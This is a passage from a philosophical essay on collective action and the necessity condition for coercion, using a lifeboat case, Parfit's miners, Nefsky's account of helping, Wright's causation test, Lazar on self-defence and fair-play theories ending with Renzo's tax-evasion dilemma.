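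| It is the same for all, and equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60% | 0.5% (5,000 deaths) | 0.25% (2,500 deaths) |
| It is the same for all, and equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100% | 0.1% (1,000 deaths) | 0.1% (1,000 deaths) |

In the bottom row, every number of other defectors from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, which is close to Kagan's assumption about the butcher's customers. The right-hand cell of the top row resembles the case of Richard's T-shirts, because the threshold is far outside the range anyone expects. The middle row shows that modest doubt about how other people will behave raises the chance of being pivotal from 5 in 100 billion to 1 in 400. Budolfson is right that nobody can calculate the effect of one act without looking at the facts, but his conclusion that the effect is close to zero requires very good information about the margin. A seller with years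 of records may have that information, but someone guessing about a danger that has never arisen probably does not.

A small probability should not be ignored just because it is small. Parfit points out that a nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million risk could design a reactor with many parts, each with that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough reactors and parts, a catastrophe would come fairly soon. Parfit applies the same reasoning to voting. If a vote in a large, close American state has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million people, the expected benefit outweighs the burden of voting as long as the average gain per person is more than half that burden.

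In a footnote, Budolfson describes an uncomfortable consequence of relying on expected effects. To protect their customers from consequentialist criticism, farmers could deliberately breed surplus animals so that no single purchase affected production. The animals would suffer more, but a consequentialist would have less reason to avoid buying meat.

### When one actor is enough

Suppose ten actors each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Stopping one actor lowers it to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. The reduction is about three percentage points rather than five, because another actor might have caused the catastrophe anyway. If a million lives are at stake, stopping one actor still saves more than 30,000 in expectation.

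An actor who faces restrictions might say that stopping her would leave most of the danger in place. That is true, but it is a weaker excuse than Mara's, because Mara's rowing saves nobody unless others row too, whereas stopping one of the ten actors lowers the risk whatever the other nine do. Each further actor the authorities stop also lowers the risk by more than the one before. With two actors left, the risk is just under 10%, and stopping one lowers it by almost five points.

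Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step alone and disagree about whether it would do good. Suppose ten research groups could each publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, and publishing would do more harm than good. Nine judge this correctly and keep quiet, but the tenth overestimates the benefits and publishes. None of the ten needs to be malicious or even careless for this to happen, because when each group acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

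If each group has a 5% chance of making this mistake, the chance that somebody publishes is the same 40% as before. With fifty groups it would be 92%, even if each were as careful as the original ten. If the ten groups voted instead, and published only if at least six were in favour, the chance would fall to about three in a million, assuming their mistakes were independent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore recommend that people in this position give some weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision first or deferring to the majority. Someone who is alone in believing that publishing would be beneficial may still have good reason not to publish, because the others' disagreement is evidence that she is wrong.

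However, majority rule is not always safer. The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one member of a group can veto something useful. The most pessimistic member decides for everyone, so beneficial projects are less likely to go ahead.

### When someone else would step in

Parfit describes a hundred miners trapped in a shaft as flood water rises. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise the lift and save all of them. Three are on their way. A fourth rescuer could join them, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If she goes elsewhere, a fifth person will take her place. Parfit concludes that she should save the ten.

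One natural way of measuring what a person achieves, crediting each participant with an equal share of the result, gives the wrong answer here. If all five rescuers go to the platform, each is credited with saving twenty of the hundred miners, which is better than saving ten people elsewhere. Yet if one rescuer stays to earn her twenty, those ten people die, even though the other four could have saved all the miners without her. In a second version of the case, there is no fifth rescuer, and one of the four could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred miners would be only twenty-five, but if she leaves, all hundred die. Parfit's principle is that an act benefits people only if they would have been worse off without it. A rescuer who follows it leaves in the first case and stays in the second.

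Replaceability is a good excuse in the miners case because the fifth person *will* take the rescuer's place if she leaves, not merely because he could. Mara's fellow refusers could row instead of her, but none of them will, so their ability to replace her saves nobody. Similarly, none of the households that turned Glenda Moore away knew that another would take her in.

People also use replaceability to excuse causing harm. Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that if he turned it down someone else would take it. Firms that develop risky technology can say the same about their competitors. If his replacement would do the same work as quickly and as well, the scientist's refusal does not reduce the number of weapons. He may have other reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to make weapons himself, but he cannot claim to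 be protecting the victims.

In practice, replacement is rarely so perfect. A less talented scientist may take longer, and if several candidates refuse, the job may stay empty. In the example with ten actors, if stopping one brings in a new actor with the same 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk goes back up to 40%. If the newcomer is twice as dangerous, the risk rises to 43%, and stopping the original actor has made things worse. If a newcomer with a 5% chance appears only half the time, stopping the original actor still removes about one and a half percentage points of risk. Anyone who wants to restrict one actor therefore has to ask who would replace her, and whether the same restriction would apply to the replacement.

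### What people do together

Sometimes everybody knows in advance that no single act will make a difference. Parfit imagines two men, X and Y, who shoot a third man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so he would have died even if only one of them had fired. A firing squad has the same structure with more people. If an act can be wrong only because of the difference it makes, neither X nor Y has done wrong, which is absurd.

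In 1984 Parfit answered that an act that harms no one by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Similarly, someone may have to perform an act that benefits no one by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people.

The principle has to specify who is in the group. The victim would have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did not help to kill him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members, by all acting differently, would have prevented the result. This works for the two gunmen, but less well if five people stand on the miners' platform when four would be enough. The rescue would have failed if any two of the five had stayed away, so there are ten smallest groups, as Parfit recognizes. The lifeboat case has the same problem, because each of the 56 possible groups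 of three refusers is a smallest group, and the principle gives no reason to blame one group more than another.

Parfit's more detailed principle comes from another example. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from thirst. A thousand altruists each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will distribute it equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. Parfit holds that each altruist ought to contribute, and that in general a person ought to act in a certain way if all of the following are true:

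- She belongs to a group whose members could each act in this way.
- They would benefit other people if enough of them did so.
- They would benefit those people most if all of them did so.
- She knows this, and believes that enough of the others will act.

Parfit adds that a person has no moral reason to join a group she knows is already large enough. For example, if the water cart is already full, one more pint will only run down the drain.

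Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, raise an objection to the third condition. Suppose one of the altruists is thirsty. If she drinks her own pint, she feels much better and none of the wounded men can tell the difference, so people do not seem to benefit most if everybody contributes. The same is then true of a second thirsty altruist, and a third. In reply, they compare a scheme in which each altruist gives her pint directly to one man. There, a thirsty altruist who kept her water would leave somebody with none. They suggest that delivering the water by cart instead should make no moral difference. This is the reasoning behind Glover's beans, and it works if small effects add up, but not if an extra pint really has no effect.

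Under Parfit's principle, people should contribute when enough others will do so and more help would still be useful. Neither version B nor version C of the lifeboat case meets this description. In version B, Mara does not believe that enough of the others will row, so the fourth condition fails. In version C, the boat already has enough rowers without her, so more help would not be useful.

By 1988 Parfit thought that his appeal to groups had been a mistake. He still held that X and Y together did something wrong, but thought that neither did so individually, in the sense of wrongness that depends on actual effects. Whether each man deserves blame depends on what he believed and intended. If neither knew that the other was about to shoot, each was trying to commit murder. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong by making the agreement, because it made the other more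 likely to fire. Parfit also observed that when trying requires no sacrifice, even a slight chance that enough others will join is a reason to try. But rowing takes effort, and a passenger who is certain that the others will refuse would only tire herself out.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky agrees with Budolfson that appealing to expected effects doesn't always work, but she doesn't conclude that contributing is pointless. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she argues that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. The act must be able to play a part in causing the result, and at the time there must be a real possibility that the result will fail to come about at least partly because too few people act that way. On this account, a pint poured into a cart can help while the cart is half-empty but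 not once it is full. Nefsky (2016) emphasizes in *Featured Philosop-her* that an act can be among the causes of something and still be superfluous.

In the lifeboat, this gives Mara a reason to row while others might still join her. The boat may fail to reach land for lack of rowers, and she can help reduce that shortage. Once fifteen people are certain to row all the way, another rower no longer helps in Nefsky's sense. But it is seldom certain that all fifteen will keep rowing. Suppose each has a 2% chance of collapsing from exhaustion. The chance that exactly one collapses, leaving the boat one rower short, is then 23%. In that case, whether the boat reaches land depends on whether a spare passenger is willing to take over.

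Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues further that other kinds of reasons cannot replace a reason based on helping. Suppose an altruist doubts that pouring in her pint of water would help, and someone tells her that she would be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst. If the pint really is useless, it is hard to see how wasting it counts as doing her part. And if showing solidarity is enough, she could keep the water and hold up a supportive banner. Nefsky accepts that fairness or participation may matter, but thinks they can add to the case for contributing only after someone has shown that contributing could be useful.

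Nefsky explains persuasively why people shouldn't give up as soon as they suspect their own contribution won't decide the outcome. It is less clear how strong a reason this gives them to contribute. Suppose an altruist could give her pint to a single injured man nearby and certainly relieve his thirst, or add it to the cart, where it might help a large effort without changing the result. Most people would tell her to give it to the man nearby. If a guaranteed benefit to one person outweighs helping without making a difference, the reason to help in this way may be fairly weak.

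### From a reason to contribute to a reason for force

Giubilini and colleagues say that an individual duty to get vaccinated would strengthen the case for compulsory vaccination. But a reason to contribute may not amount to a duty, and even a duty may not be enforceable.

The expected effect of one actor's defection can be large enough to justify force. If her defection would cause 25,000 deaths in expectation, and taking the precaution is easy, threatening her seems no harder to justify than threatening to throw the idle swimmer's camera into the sea. If it would cause 0.00005 deaths in expectation, she may still have a reason to be careful, but the threat is much harder to defend, because the penalty would do her certain harm to remove an extremely small risk to other people.

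If a person's contribution would help without making a difference, it is an even weaker reason to force them. Suppose the willing passengers don't make Mara row, and the boat reaches land, as it would have if she had rowed. Perhaps she should have helped, and they may resent that she didn't. But nobody died because they didn't force her, so they cannot say that forcing her was necessary to save their lives.

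Those who coerce are in a different position from Mara, though, because they can usually coerce more than one person. Return to the 1,001 actors, each with a 50% chance of defecting, and suppose that 401 defections are enough to kill a million people. About 500 actors will defect, so the catastrophe is almost certain. One actor's defection is pivotal only if exactly 400 others defect, which again has a chance of about 5 in 100 billion. Suppose that a government can compel 300 of the actors, chosen at random, to take the precaution. About 350 of the remaining 701 will defect, and the chance of a catastrophe falls to less than 1 in 10,000. Each of the 300 can correctly say that the government could have left her alone at almost no risk to anyone, but if it had exempted them all, a million people would almost certainly have died.

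## What has to be necessary: the person, the act of coercion or the rule

Whether those 300 actors have a legitimate complaint depends on what exactly has to be necessary. When the harm depends on many people, the necessity condition has at least three readings. Applied to Mara, they are:

1. Her contribution must be necessary. The others may force her to row only if the boat cannot reach land without her rowing.
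2. Coercing her must be necessary. The others may force her only if every plan that leaves her alone would either fail or require more force against other people.
3. A coercive rule covering everyone must be necessary. The others may force her if the boat cannot reach land without such a rule, even if it could manage without her in particular.

The first two readings can give different answers. In version A, where all twenty passengers must row, the fifteen volunteers are as necessary as the five who refuse, but nobody has to force the volunteers. Conversely, suppose that in version C three of the fifteen volunteers say they will stop unless Mara rows too, and nobody can talk them out of it. If the others leave her alone, they have only twelve rowers and must force three people to row. If they force her, they have sixteen, one more than they need. Forcing her is therefore the least coercive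 way to save everyone, even though her rowing is superfluous.

| What must be necessary | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's contribution | The others may force all 5 who refuse | They may force nobody | They may force nobody |
| Coercing that person | They may force all 5 | They may force nobody | They may force nobody |
| A rule covering everyone | They may force all 5 | They need some coercive rule, but perhaps not one that makes everyone row | They need no rule, as long as the 15 keep rowing |

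In version B, the first two readings rule out forcing any of the eight refusers to row, and all twenty passengers die as a result. A condition meant to prevent pointless force should not have this effect.

Nicolás Maloberti (2009) states the condition strictly in *Libertarianism and the Possibility of the Legitimate State*. He argues that a person in serious danger may force others to help only if their help is "the only available alternative", so there must be no voluntary solution. In his example, a lost hiker will probably freeze to death unless he spends the night in a cabin whose owner refuses to let him in. A second cabin with an equally unwilling owner would create the same difficulty as the second bystander beside the pond, unless the condition requires only that the hiker needs shelter from one of the two owners. For the state, Maloberti asks whether people could escape the danger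 without a tax-funded monopoly on justice and protection, but not whether they could escape it without any particular taxpayer's contribution.

### A weaker sense of "necessary"

Perhaps the first reading goes wrong only because its sense of "necessary" is too strict. Lawyers have a similar problem in deciding who caused an injury. Under the traditional test, a defendant caused an injury if it would not have happened but for what the defendant did. Wright and Puppe (2016) explain in *Causation* that this test fails when there were more causes than the injury required. Under it, neither of Parfit's gunmen would count as having caused the victim's death, since either bullet alone would have been fatal.

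In *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), Richard Wright proposed a different test, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. A set is sufficient if its conditions were all actually present and were together enough to produce the result. An element is necessary if the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. In Wright's example, seven polluters each release one unit of waste, and five units are enough to cause the injury. Any five polluters form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to that set because the other four would not be enough. All seven are therefore causes, even though the injury would still have happened without any one of them.

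Version B has the same structure, provided a refusal can be a cause. The boat needs fifteen of its twenty passengers to row, so it will be lost if six refuse. Mara's refusal and any five others are therefore sufficient for the loss, but those five alone are not. Eight passengers refuse, which gives 28 possible sets of six refusals, and Mara's is in 21 of them. If the boat is lost, she and the other seven who refused are all among the people who caused the loss.

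The test also applies to good results. If all twenty passengers row, each belongs to some group of fifteen that would have been enough, and so helps to cause the rescue. But the condition would no longer limit force at all if one revised the first reading to let the others force anyone whose rowing would be a cause of the rescue in Wright's sense. The revised condition would rightly let them force the refusers in version B, but it would also let them force the five idle passengers in version C, whom the rescue can plainly do without. Once those five were rowing, they would be as much a cause of the rescue as the volunteers.

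Wright designed the test to establish what caused something that has already happened, and he does not think causing an injury is enough to make a person liable for it. In *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987), he asks separately whether the defendant acted wrongfully, whether the wrongful aspect of her conduct contributed to the injury, and whether some principle excuses her even so. One such principle, which Wright and Puppe call the "no worse off" limitation, may excuse a defendant if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible. It could excuse Mara if a storm would have sunk the boat regardless, but not on the ground that seven other people also wrongly refused to row.

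Wright's test is therefore a good answer to Mara if the boat is lost and she says she had nothing to do with it. But the willing passengers have to decide what to do while the boat can still be saved, and for that they need to compare their options.

### Necessity in self-defence

Philosophers have worked out the necessity condition in most detail for self-defence. On the simple account, a defender may not kill an attacker if he could save himself by breaking her leg. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argues that this is too simple, because different options usually have different chances of success. Suppose that disarming the attacker, which would break one of her ribs, has a 50% chance of saving the defender's life, while shooting her dead has a 90% chance. On the simple account, he must disarm her despite the lower chance of success. Lazar instead compares the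 options in pairs, and counts the more harmful of the two as necessary only if its additional protection justifies the additional harm.

He applies this test to the evidence a reasonable person would have in the defender's place, whatever the facts turn out to be. A perfectly aimed shot could nearly always have disabled the attacker without killing her. If that possibility alone made killing unnecessary, killing in self-defence would almost never be justified.

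Lazar's account rules out an option only if a less harmful one is available. If the defender can save himself only by shooting the attacker dead or beheading her with a sword, and both are equally likely to work, both satisfy the condition because they do equal harm. The same reasoning applies to the 56 groups of three in version B. Mara can show that the others could force one of the 35 groups that leave her out, but doing so would involve just as much force.

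Lazar also thinks that when people act together, the condition should apply to their whole plan. Suppose that X, Y and Z attack A, B and C. Acting alone, each defender must kill his own attacker to survive. Together, the defenders have two other plans, which are equally likely to succeed. They can subdue all three attackers and injure them seriously, or they can kill X and injure only Y and Z. A would personally injure both Y and Z under the first plan, but only Z under the second. If A counts only the harm he does himself, he should prefer the second plan, and X will die unnecessarily. Lazar concludes that A should instead follow the plan that does the least harm overall.

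He draws this conclusion about war, where the death of one enemy soldier usually contributes little or nothing to victory. An attack that looks unnecessary on its own may still be necessary as part of a strategy. But restraint in one place does not justify excessive force in another. In the lifeboat, a rower who beats a refuser for no purpose is not excused because everyone else was gentle.

This is the best support for the third reading in the ethics of self-defence. The willing passengers are acting together, since each means to do her part in bringing the boat ashore and relies on the others to do theirs. They may therefore force Mara as part of a plan to force three people, even though they could have chosen a plan without her. But the plan must not use more force than necessary, so Lazar's argument does not justify forcing all eight when three would be enough.

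The people who might use force sometimes act separately. *Necessity and Other-Defence* considers an attacker whom either of two people could stop, the first only by killing her and the second by injuring her slightly. On an agent-centred view, each person compares only their own options, so the first may kill her. The paper defends a target-centred view, on which the attacker should suffer no more harm than is needed to stop her, no matter who inflicts it. If the second person is able and willing to act, the first must hold back. If the second might not act, the first may have a duty to try to persuade them to. In the lifeboat, a passenger who reaches for the gun must therefore stop if another is about to persuade three of the refusers to row.

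Mara might argue that this view favors her, because she is a target and the least force she has to suffer is none. But the paper compares ways of stopping a single attacker, and it sets aside cases in which several people pose a threat together and the harm could fall on any of them. Its nearest case involves two bystanders. If the victim saves himself, one bystander will lose two toes. If a rescuer saves him, a different bystander will lose one toe. The paper suggests that the rescuer should act, because the bystanders are equally innocent and neither has a special claim to be spared. The bystander who loses a toe cannot complain merely that someone else could have been hurt instead. Mara's complaint in version B is weaker still, because she at least has a duty to row.

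### Who should row in version B

The willing passengers now have to choose a plan. They could hold a lottery and force three of the eight refusers to row, so that each has a 3 in 8 chance of being chosen. They could force all eight to row for the whole journey. Or they could make all twenty passengers take turns, with fifteen rowing at any time, so that each rows for three quarters of the journey.

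The table compares these plans, counting one person's rowing for the whole journey as one unit of work and assuming that more than fifteen rowers would not make the trip shorter. It also includes a fourth plan, in which the volunteers row all the way and the eight refusers take turns at the three remaining oars.

| Plan | Refusers made to row | Total forced rowing | Most that any refuser rows |
|---|---|---|---|
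| Lottery for three places | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All eight row throughout | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| All twenty take turns | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| The eight share three oars | 8 | 3 | 0.375 |

Forcing all eight to row throughout is never better than the other plans on any of these measures, and is usually worse. Compared with the lottery, it makes five more people row for no gain in safety. Among the original three plans, the lottery makes the fewest people row and involves the least forced rowing. But the three who lose the draw must row all the way to land, while the other five, who also refused, do not row at all. If they take turns, no one has to row the whole way.

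The number of people coerced also depends on what counts as coercion. In a lottery, all eight refusers have to accept the draw and are threatened with a penalty if they lose and still refuse. If a threat counts as coercion, the lottery coerces all eight, although five of them never have to do anything.

None of the three ways of counting is right in every case. If the worst part is the force itself, for example because the others have to tie each refuser to her seat, it is better to force as few people as possible. If the work is exhausting, it matters more that nobody does too much of it. Some burdens, such as a soldier's death, cannot be shared by taking turns, but an army can use a lottery to give eight conscripts the same chance of being sent to the front.

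The fourth plan shows that little of the third plan comes from necessity. It requires no more forced rowing in total than the lottery, and no refuser rows for more than three eighths of the journey. If the only aim is to minimize force against the refusers, this plan is much better than making all twenty take turns. Making everyone take turns shifts three units of rowing from the twelve volunteers to the refusers, even though the boat would arrive under either plan.

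Lazar's account leaves some room for this transfer, because it also counts costs to the defenders. If disarming an attacker would leave the defender with a broken arm, he may ask whether avoiding that injury justifies harming the attacker more. Similarly, if the last hours at the oars are the hardest, sparing the volunteers those hours may justify asking more of the refusers. If strain increases with the square of the time rowed, the twenty passengers' total strain is 13.1 units under the fourth plan, but only 11.3 if everyone takes turns. If strain increases in proportion to time, the total is fifteen under both plans, and the case for turns would have to rest on fairness rather than necessity.

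### Why a rule may have to cover everyone

In all these plans, the passengers know that the boat needs fifteen rowers and know who will row without coercion. People facing a real danger seldom know either, and their ignorance can make a much wider rule necessary.

Suppose the volunteers know only that the threshold is between thirteen and twenty, with each number equally likely. If they force three refusers, they have fifteen rowers and a 3 in 8 chance of reaching land. Each further person they force raises the chance by 12.5 percentage points, which saves an expected 2.5 of the twenty lives. They can be certain of surviving only if they force all eight. On the evidence they have, forcing the eighth person is as necessary as forcing the first, even if thirteen rowers would have been enough.

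Exemptions can also lead volunteers to stop rowing, because some may be unwilling to row while others sit idle. Suppose the volunteers in version B force three people to row and exempt the other five. One volunteer will tolerate four idle passengers but not five, so she stops, which leaves six idle. A second volunteer will tolerate five but not six, so he stops too. If each remaining volunteer will tolerate exactly one more idle passenger than the last, all twelve stop and the boat is lost. If the volunteers had forced four people instead of three, only four passengers would have been idle and nobody would have stopped.

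How many people the rule must cover depends on how much idleness the volunteers will tolerate in others. If one volunteer will stop rowing when one person is idle, another when two are, and so on, a single exemption will make them all stop one after another, so the rule has to include everybody. But if most volunteers would keep rowing whatever the others did, exemptions would do no harm. A defender of a universal rule therefore needs evidence about how people respond to exemptions, and can't just assume that everyone will demand one.

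The third argument concerns assurance. Suppose that each of the twenty passengers would gladly row if she could count on at least fourteen others, but doubts that fourteen others will. Nobody wants to tire herself out in a boat that won't arrive, so nobody rows, even though nobody is trying to free ride. A rule that penalizes anyone who sits idle assures each passenger that the others will row, because she can see that it gives them a reason to. Once they are all rowing, none of them wants to stop.

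Such a rule threatens twenty people but may never have to punish anyone, and it requires only what each of them would do willingly if she trusted the others. If we measure coercion by how much people are made to do against their will, the rule may be less coercive than forcing three passengers who would rather stay idle whatever the rest do. If some of the eight in version B are refusing only because they expect the rescue to fail, telling them that everyone must row may be enough to persuade them.

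However, assurance does not always require threats. The passengers could each promise to row on condition that fourteen others make the same promise, or they could start rowing together and count the oars. Maloberti's condition would require them to try such voluntary solutions first. *Necessity and Other-Defence* suggests that people may have a duty to influence what others do before resorting to greater harm, and this duty would require the same. Penalties become necessary when people cannot see who is contributing or have reason to expect others to break their promises, which is more likely in a country of millions than in a boat.

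### Schemes that can spare some people

The obvious objection is that large schemes, such as taxation and vaccination, work without full participation. If a scheme works without a tenth of the population, coercing that tenth seems unnecessary. The objector can accept the third reading and still argue that a universal rule is unnecessary, because a rule with exemptions would be less coercive and work just as well.

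The best reply is that some people would still evade the rule if others were exempt from it. Suppose a scheme needs 85% of people to take part, and a rule binding everyone achieves 90%. Because the scheme survives when a tenth of people evade the rule, the objector proposes to exempt a tenth of the population. But some of those still bound will evade it. If a tenth of them do, participation falls to 81% and the scheme fails. The scheme's survival under the original rule shows only that it can tolerate the evasion that occurs when everyone is bound.

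This reply only partly answers the objection. In the example, the authorities could exempt about one person in eighteen and still have 85% taking part. They may say that they need this margin in case something goes wrong, and they are partly right. Suppose again that each rower in version B independently has a 2% chance of collapsing before the boat reaches land. At least fifteen must keep rowing.

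| Refusers forced to row | Chance of reaching land | Expected lives saved by forcing the last of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 14.8 |
| 4 | 96% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.7 |
| 6 | 99.96% | 0.08 |
| 7 | 99.997% | 0.007 |
| 8 | 99.9998% | 0.0005 |

It would be reckless to force only three, because there would be about a one in four chance that everyone dies. Forcing a fourth and a fifth is easy to justify. But the eighth would have to row all the way to land and would save only one two-thousandth of a life in expectation. Somewhere between the fifth and the eighth, the added safety stops justifying the added force, and that point would come sooner if the work were more dangerous or exhausting. A safety margin can therefore justify forcing more people than the threshold requires, though not everyone in this boat.

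The authorities might also argue that exemptions would spread until too few people complied. That danger is serious if anyone can have an exemption by asking, but much smaller if exemptions depend on a lottery or on a reason that other people accept, such as illness. Giubilini and Savulescu's burdensome opt-out procedure has a similar advantage, because few people will go through it to avoid a small inconvenience. A universal rule is sometimes easier to administer, but that does not make coercion necessary. On Maloberti's account, the state may coerce people only to provide benefits that voluntary cooperation cannot secure, and if voluntary cooperation would provide them at a certain minimum level, it does not matter that the state would be more efficient.

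None of these arguments applies to an exemption that nobody hears about. Suppose a tax inspector can quietly drop the case against one evader. The lost revenue is negligible, and no other taxpayer will find out and stop paying. There is good reason not to give inspectors a general power to do this, since people would soon discover it and offer bribes. But that does not make this evader's money necessary to the scheme. If the inspector ought to make the evader pay, the reason must be what the evader owes to the people who have already paid.

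## Fair shares of a common rescue

Taxpayers who have paid in full can complain about an evader even if the treasury does not need her money. They paid so that everyone could have courts and hospitals, and she left the paying to them. Because their complaint does not depend on her contribution being necessary, it might explain how a collective duty applies to each member of the group.

### Doing one's part in return

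The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the underlying principle in 1955. He argued that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they acquire a right that those who have benefited should follow the rules too. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. He applied it to just schemes that demand some sacrifice and work only if nearly everyone cooperates, though any one person could enjoy the benefits without doing her part. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls limited the principle to people who had voluntarily accepted a scheme's benefits, and based ordinary citizens' obligations on a duty to support just institutions instead.

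Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, gives the example of a potluck supper to which each neighbour is supposed to bring a dish. A guest who brings nothing and eats what the others cooked treats them unfairly.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a neighbourhood whose residents set up a public-address system, with each having to spend one day a year entertaining the others. One resident never agreed to this, but has sometimes opened his window and enjoyed listening. Nozick argued that this resident need not give up a day when his turn comes, because people cannot acquire a claim on someone merely by giving him things he did not ask for. Otherwise, a stranger could throw books into people's houses and demand payment.

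A. John Simmons thinks that a person's obligation in such cases depends on whether she accepted the benefit. Accepting a good that nobody can avoid receiving means taking it "knowingly and willingly". The guest accepted the supper when she filled her plate. Few people do anything comparable with national defence, which protects them whether they want it or not, so on this view fair play binds few citizens to their state.

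Klosko thinks Nozick's example is persuasive because the broadcasts are a luxury. He argues that people can owe a contribution for benefits they never accepted if the benefits are worth the effort of producing them and indispensable to a satisfactory life, and if both benefits and burdens are shared fairly. National defence can meet these conditions. Klosko presumes that a resident would be willing to pay for it if she had to, but he does not treat this as a kind of consent. In his view, she owes a contribution because other people have borne burdens to protect her.

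The five idle passengers in version C seem to meet Klosko's conditions as well. Fifteen others are rowing them to land, and the five will die if they don't reach it. If all twenty took turns, the division of work would be fair. Simmons might excuse a passenger who sincerely wanted to wait for the current and never accepted the others' help, but Klosko would not.

Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green suspect that Klosko is relying on a different principle. If defence is so important, they argue, the reason to contribute seems to be that other people need defence. Klosko replies by comparing Anne, whom a community's army protects, with Ben, who lives outside the area it defends. If neither contributes, the community has a stronger complaint against Anne. Carl, whom another country defends, owes his contribution to that country.

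These comparisons show that receiving a benefit gives Anne an additional reason to contribute, but not that other people's danger gives Ben no reason. Suppose an idle passenger could reach land on her own raft. She gains nothing from the others' rowing, so fair play gives her no reason to row, even if they will die without her help.

### Sharing the burden of a rescue

Wellman's principle of fairness applies even to a citizen whose compliance is not necessary. In *Doing One's Fair Share*, from his 2005 book with Simmons, he argues that the danger to others, which he had used to justify coercion, also gives each person a duty to help. He notes that people accept a duty to rescue more readily than a right to coerce others into rescuing. But the duty to rescue cannot by itself require each citizen to obey, because one citizen who breaks the law does not plunge her country into lawlessness. Wellman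 therefore adds that the burden on those who comply grows as fewer people do, and that each person owes a fair share of that burden.

Fairness is also meant to explain why she must obey her own state instead of, say, sending the money to a famine-relief charity. If everyone chose how to help, there would be no common set of rules and nobody would be safe. She could safely choose for herself only because others obey, so she would be free riding on them.

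| | Simmons: return for benefits accepted | Klosko: return for indispensable benefits | Wellman: fair share of a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest who brings nothing to the potluck | Owes a dish | Owes a dish | Owes nothing on this ground, since nobody is in danger |
| Resident who merely overhears the broadcasts | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Citizen whom the army protects without her asking | Owes nothing | Owes a contribution | Owes a contribution |
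| Passenger with her own raft, when the others need rowers | Owes nothing | Owes nothing | Owes her turn at the oars |

### Renzo's dilemma

In 2008 Renzo argued that the two parts of Wellman's theory can conflict. Suppose an Italian taxpayer can evade her taxes undetected. She knows that Italy will survive without her money, and that the money would save more lives in a much poorer country, because most of what Italy spends on people in need goes to Italians, who are usually in less danger. Should she pay her taxes?

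If rescue takes priority, she should evade her taxes and send the money abroad. So should other Italians in her position, as long as there are too few of them to endanger the state. But then a citizen has a duty to obey only when the state's survival depends on her obedience, which it hardly ever does. Wellman wanted to defend a duty that every citizen always has, even if something more important can sometimes outweigh it.

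If fairness takes priority, she should pay, although more people will die as a result. Every citizen then has a duty to obey, but the danger to others no longer explains that duty. Renzo concludes that Wellman would have abandoned his own theory for one based on fair play.

Wellman might reply that nobody knows how much evasion a state can survive. That is a good reason for caution, but not for someone who knows that her own evasion will do no damage. Wellman also says that in politics there can be no rescue without fairness. Renzo accepts this for citizens in general but denies it for one secret evader.

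Each side of the dilemma is less damaging than Renzo suggests. If rescue takes priority, the duty to pay may still exist but be outweighed. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to pull a child out of a pond still had a duty to keep the appointment, and she owes the friend an explanation. Renzo can answer that people in poor countries will be in greater danger next year too, so the duty to pay would be outweighed every year and would do little to justify taxing people.

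Even if fairness takes priority, rescue may still have a role. Suppose three sisters take turns looking after their sick father. Someone has to come because he is ill, and the youngest has to come on Tuesday because it is her turn. If she stays at home, she is unfair to her sisters, but they would have no turns to take if their father were well. Wellman can similarly say that other people's danger creates the duty and fairness divides it. Unlike Hart's principle, this does not require anyone to have received anything in return.

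However, dividing the burden fairly does not show that fairness should outweigh lives. Suppose the taxpayer owes €10,000, which would save two people abroad, and Italy has 40 million other taxpayers. If they made up the shortfall, each would pay a fortieth of a cent. Their complaint hardly seems more important than two deaths.

Usually she does not have to choose, because she can pay the tax and also send some of her remaining money abroad. Rescue and taxation conflict only if she is already giving as much as the duty of easy rescue requires, and few tax evaders give that much. Renzo's dilemma is still a problem for Wellman's theory, but it gives almost no tax evader a good excuse.

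Wellman could also remove much of the conflict by accepting that Italy should spend its money where the danger is greatest. Renzo thinks the theory commits Wellman to this. If Cathy's small car has room for only one of two strangers having seizures, the driver should take the one more likely to die. But most people expect a state to give its own citizens priority. Wellman defends this partly by pointing out that inequality within a country can make rights worthless, for example when a poor farmer runs for the Senate against someone who owns newspapers and television stations. Renzo replies that limits on campaign spending would protect the farmer's right and leave most of the money for people in greater need.

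Even if the evader did the right thing, the state might still be justified in penalizing her. Officials cannot easily distinguish her from people who keep the money, and exempting everyone who claimed to have given it away would attract many false claims. But the state's justification for coercing her could not then be that she failed in her duty.

### Herd immunity and a duty to vaccinate

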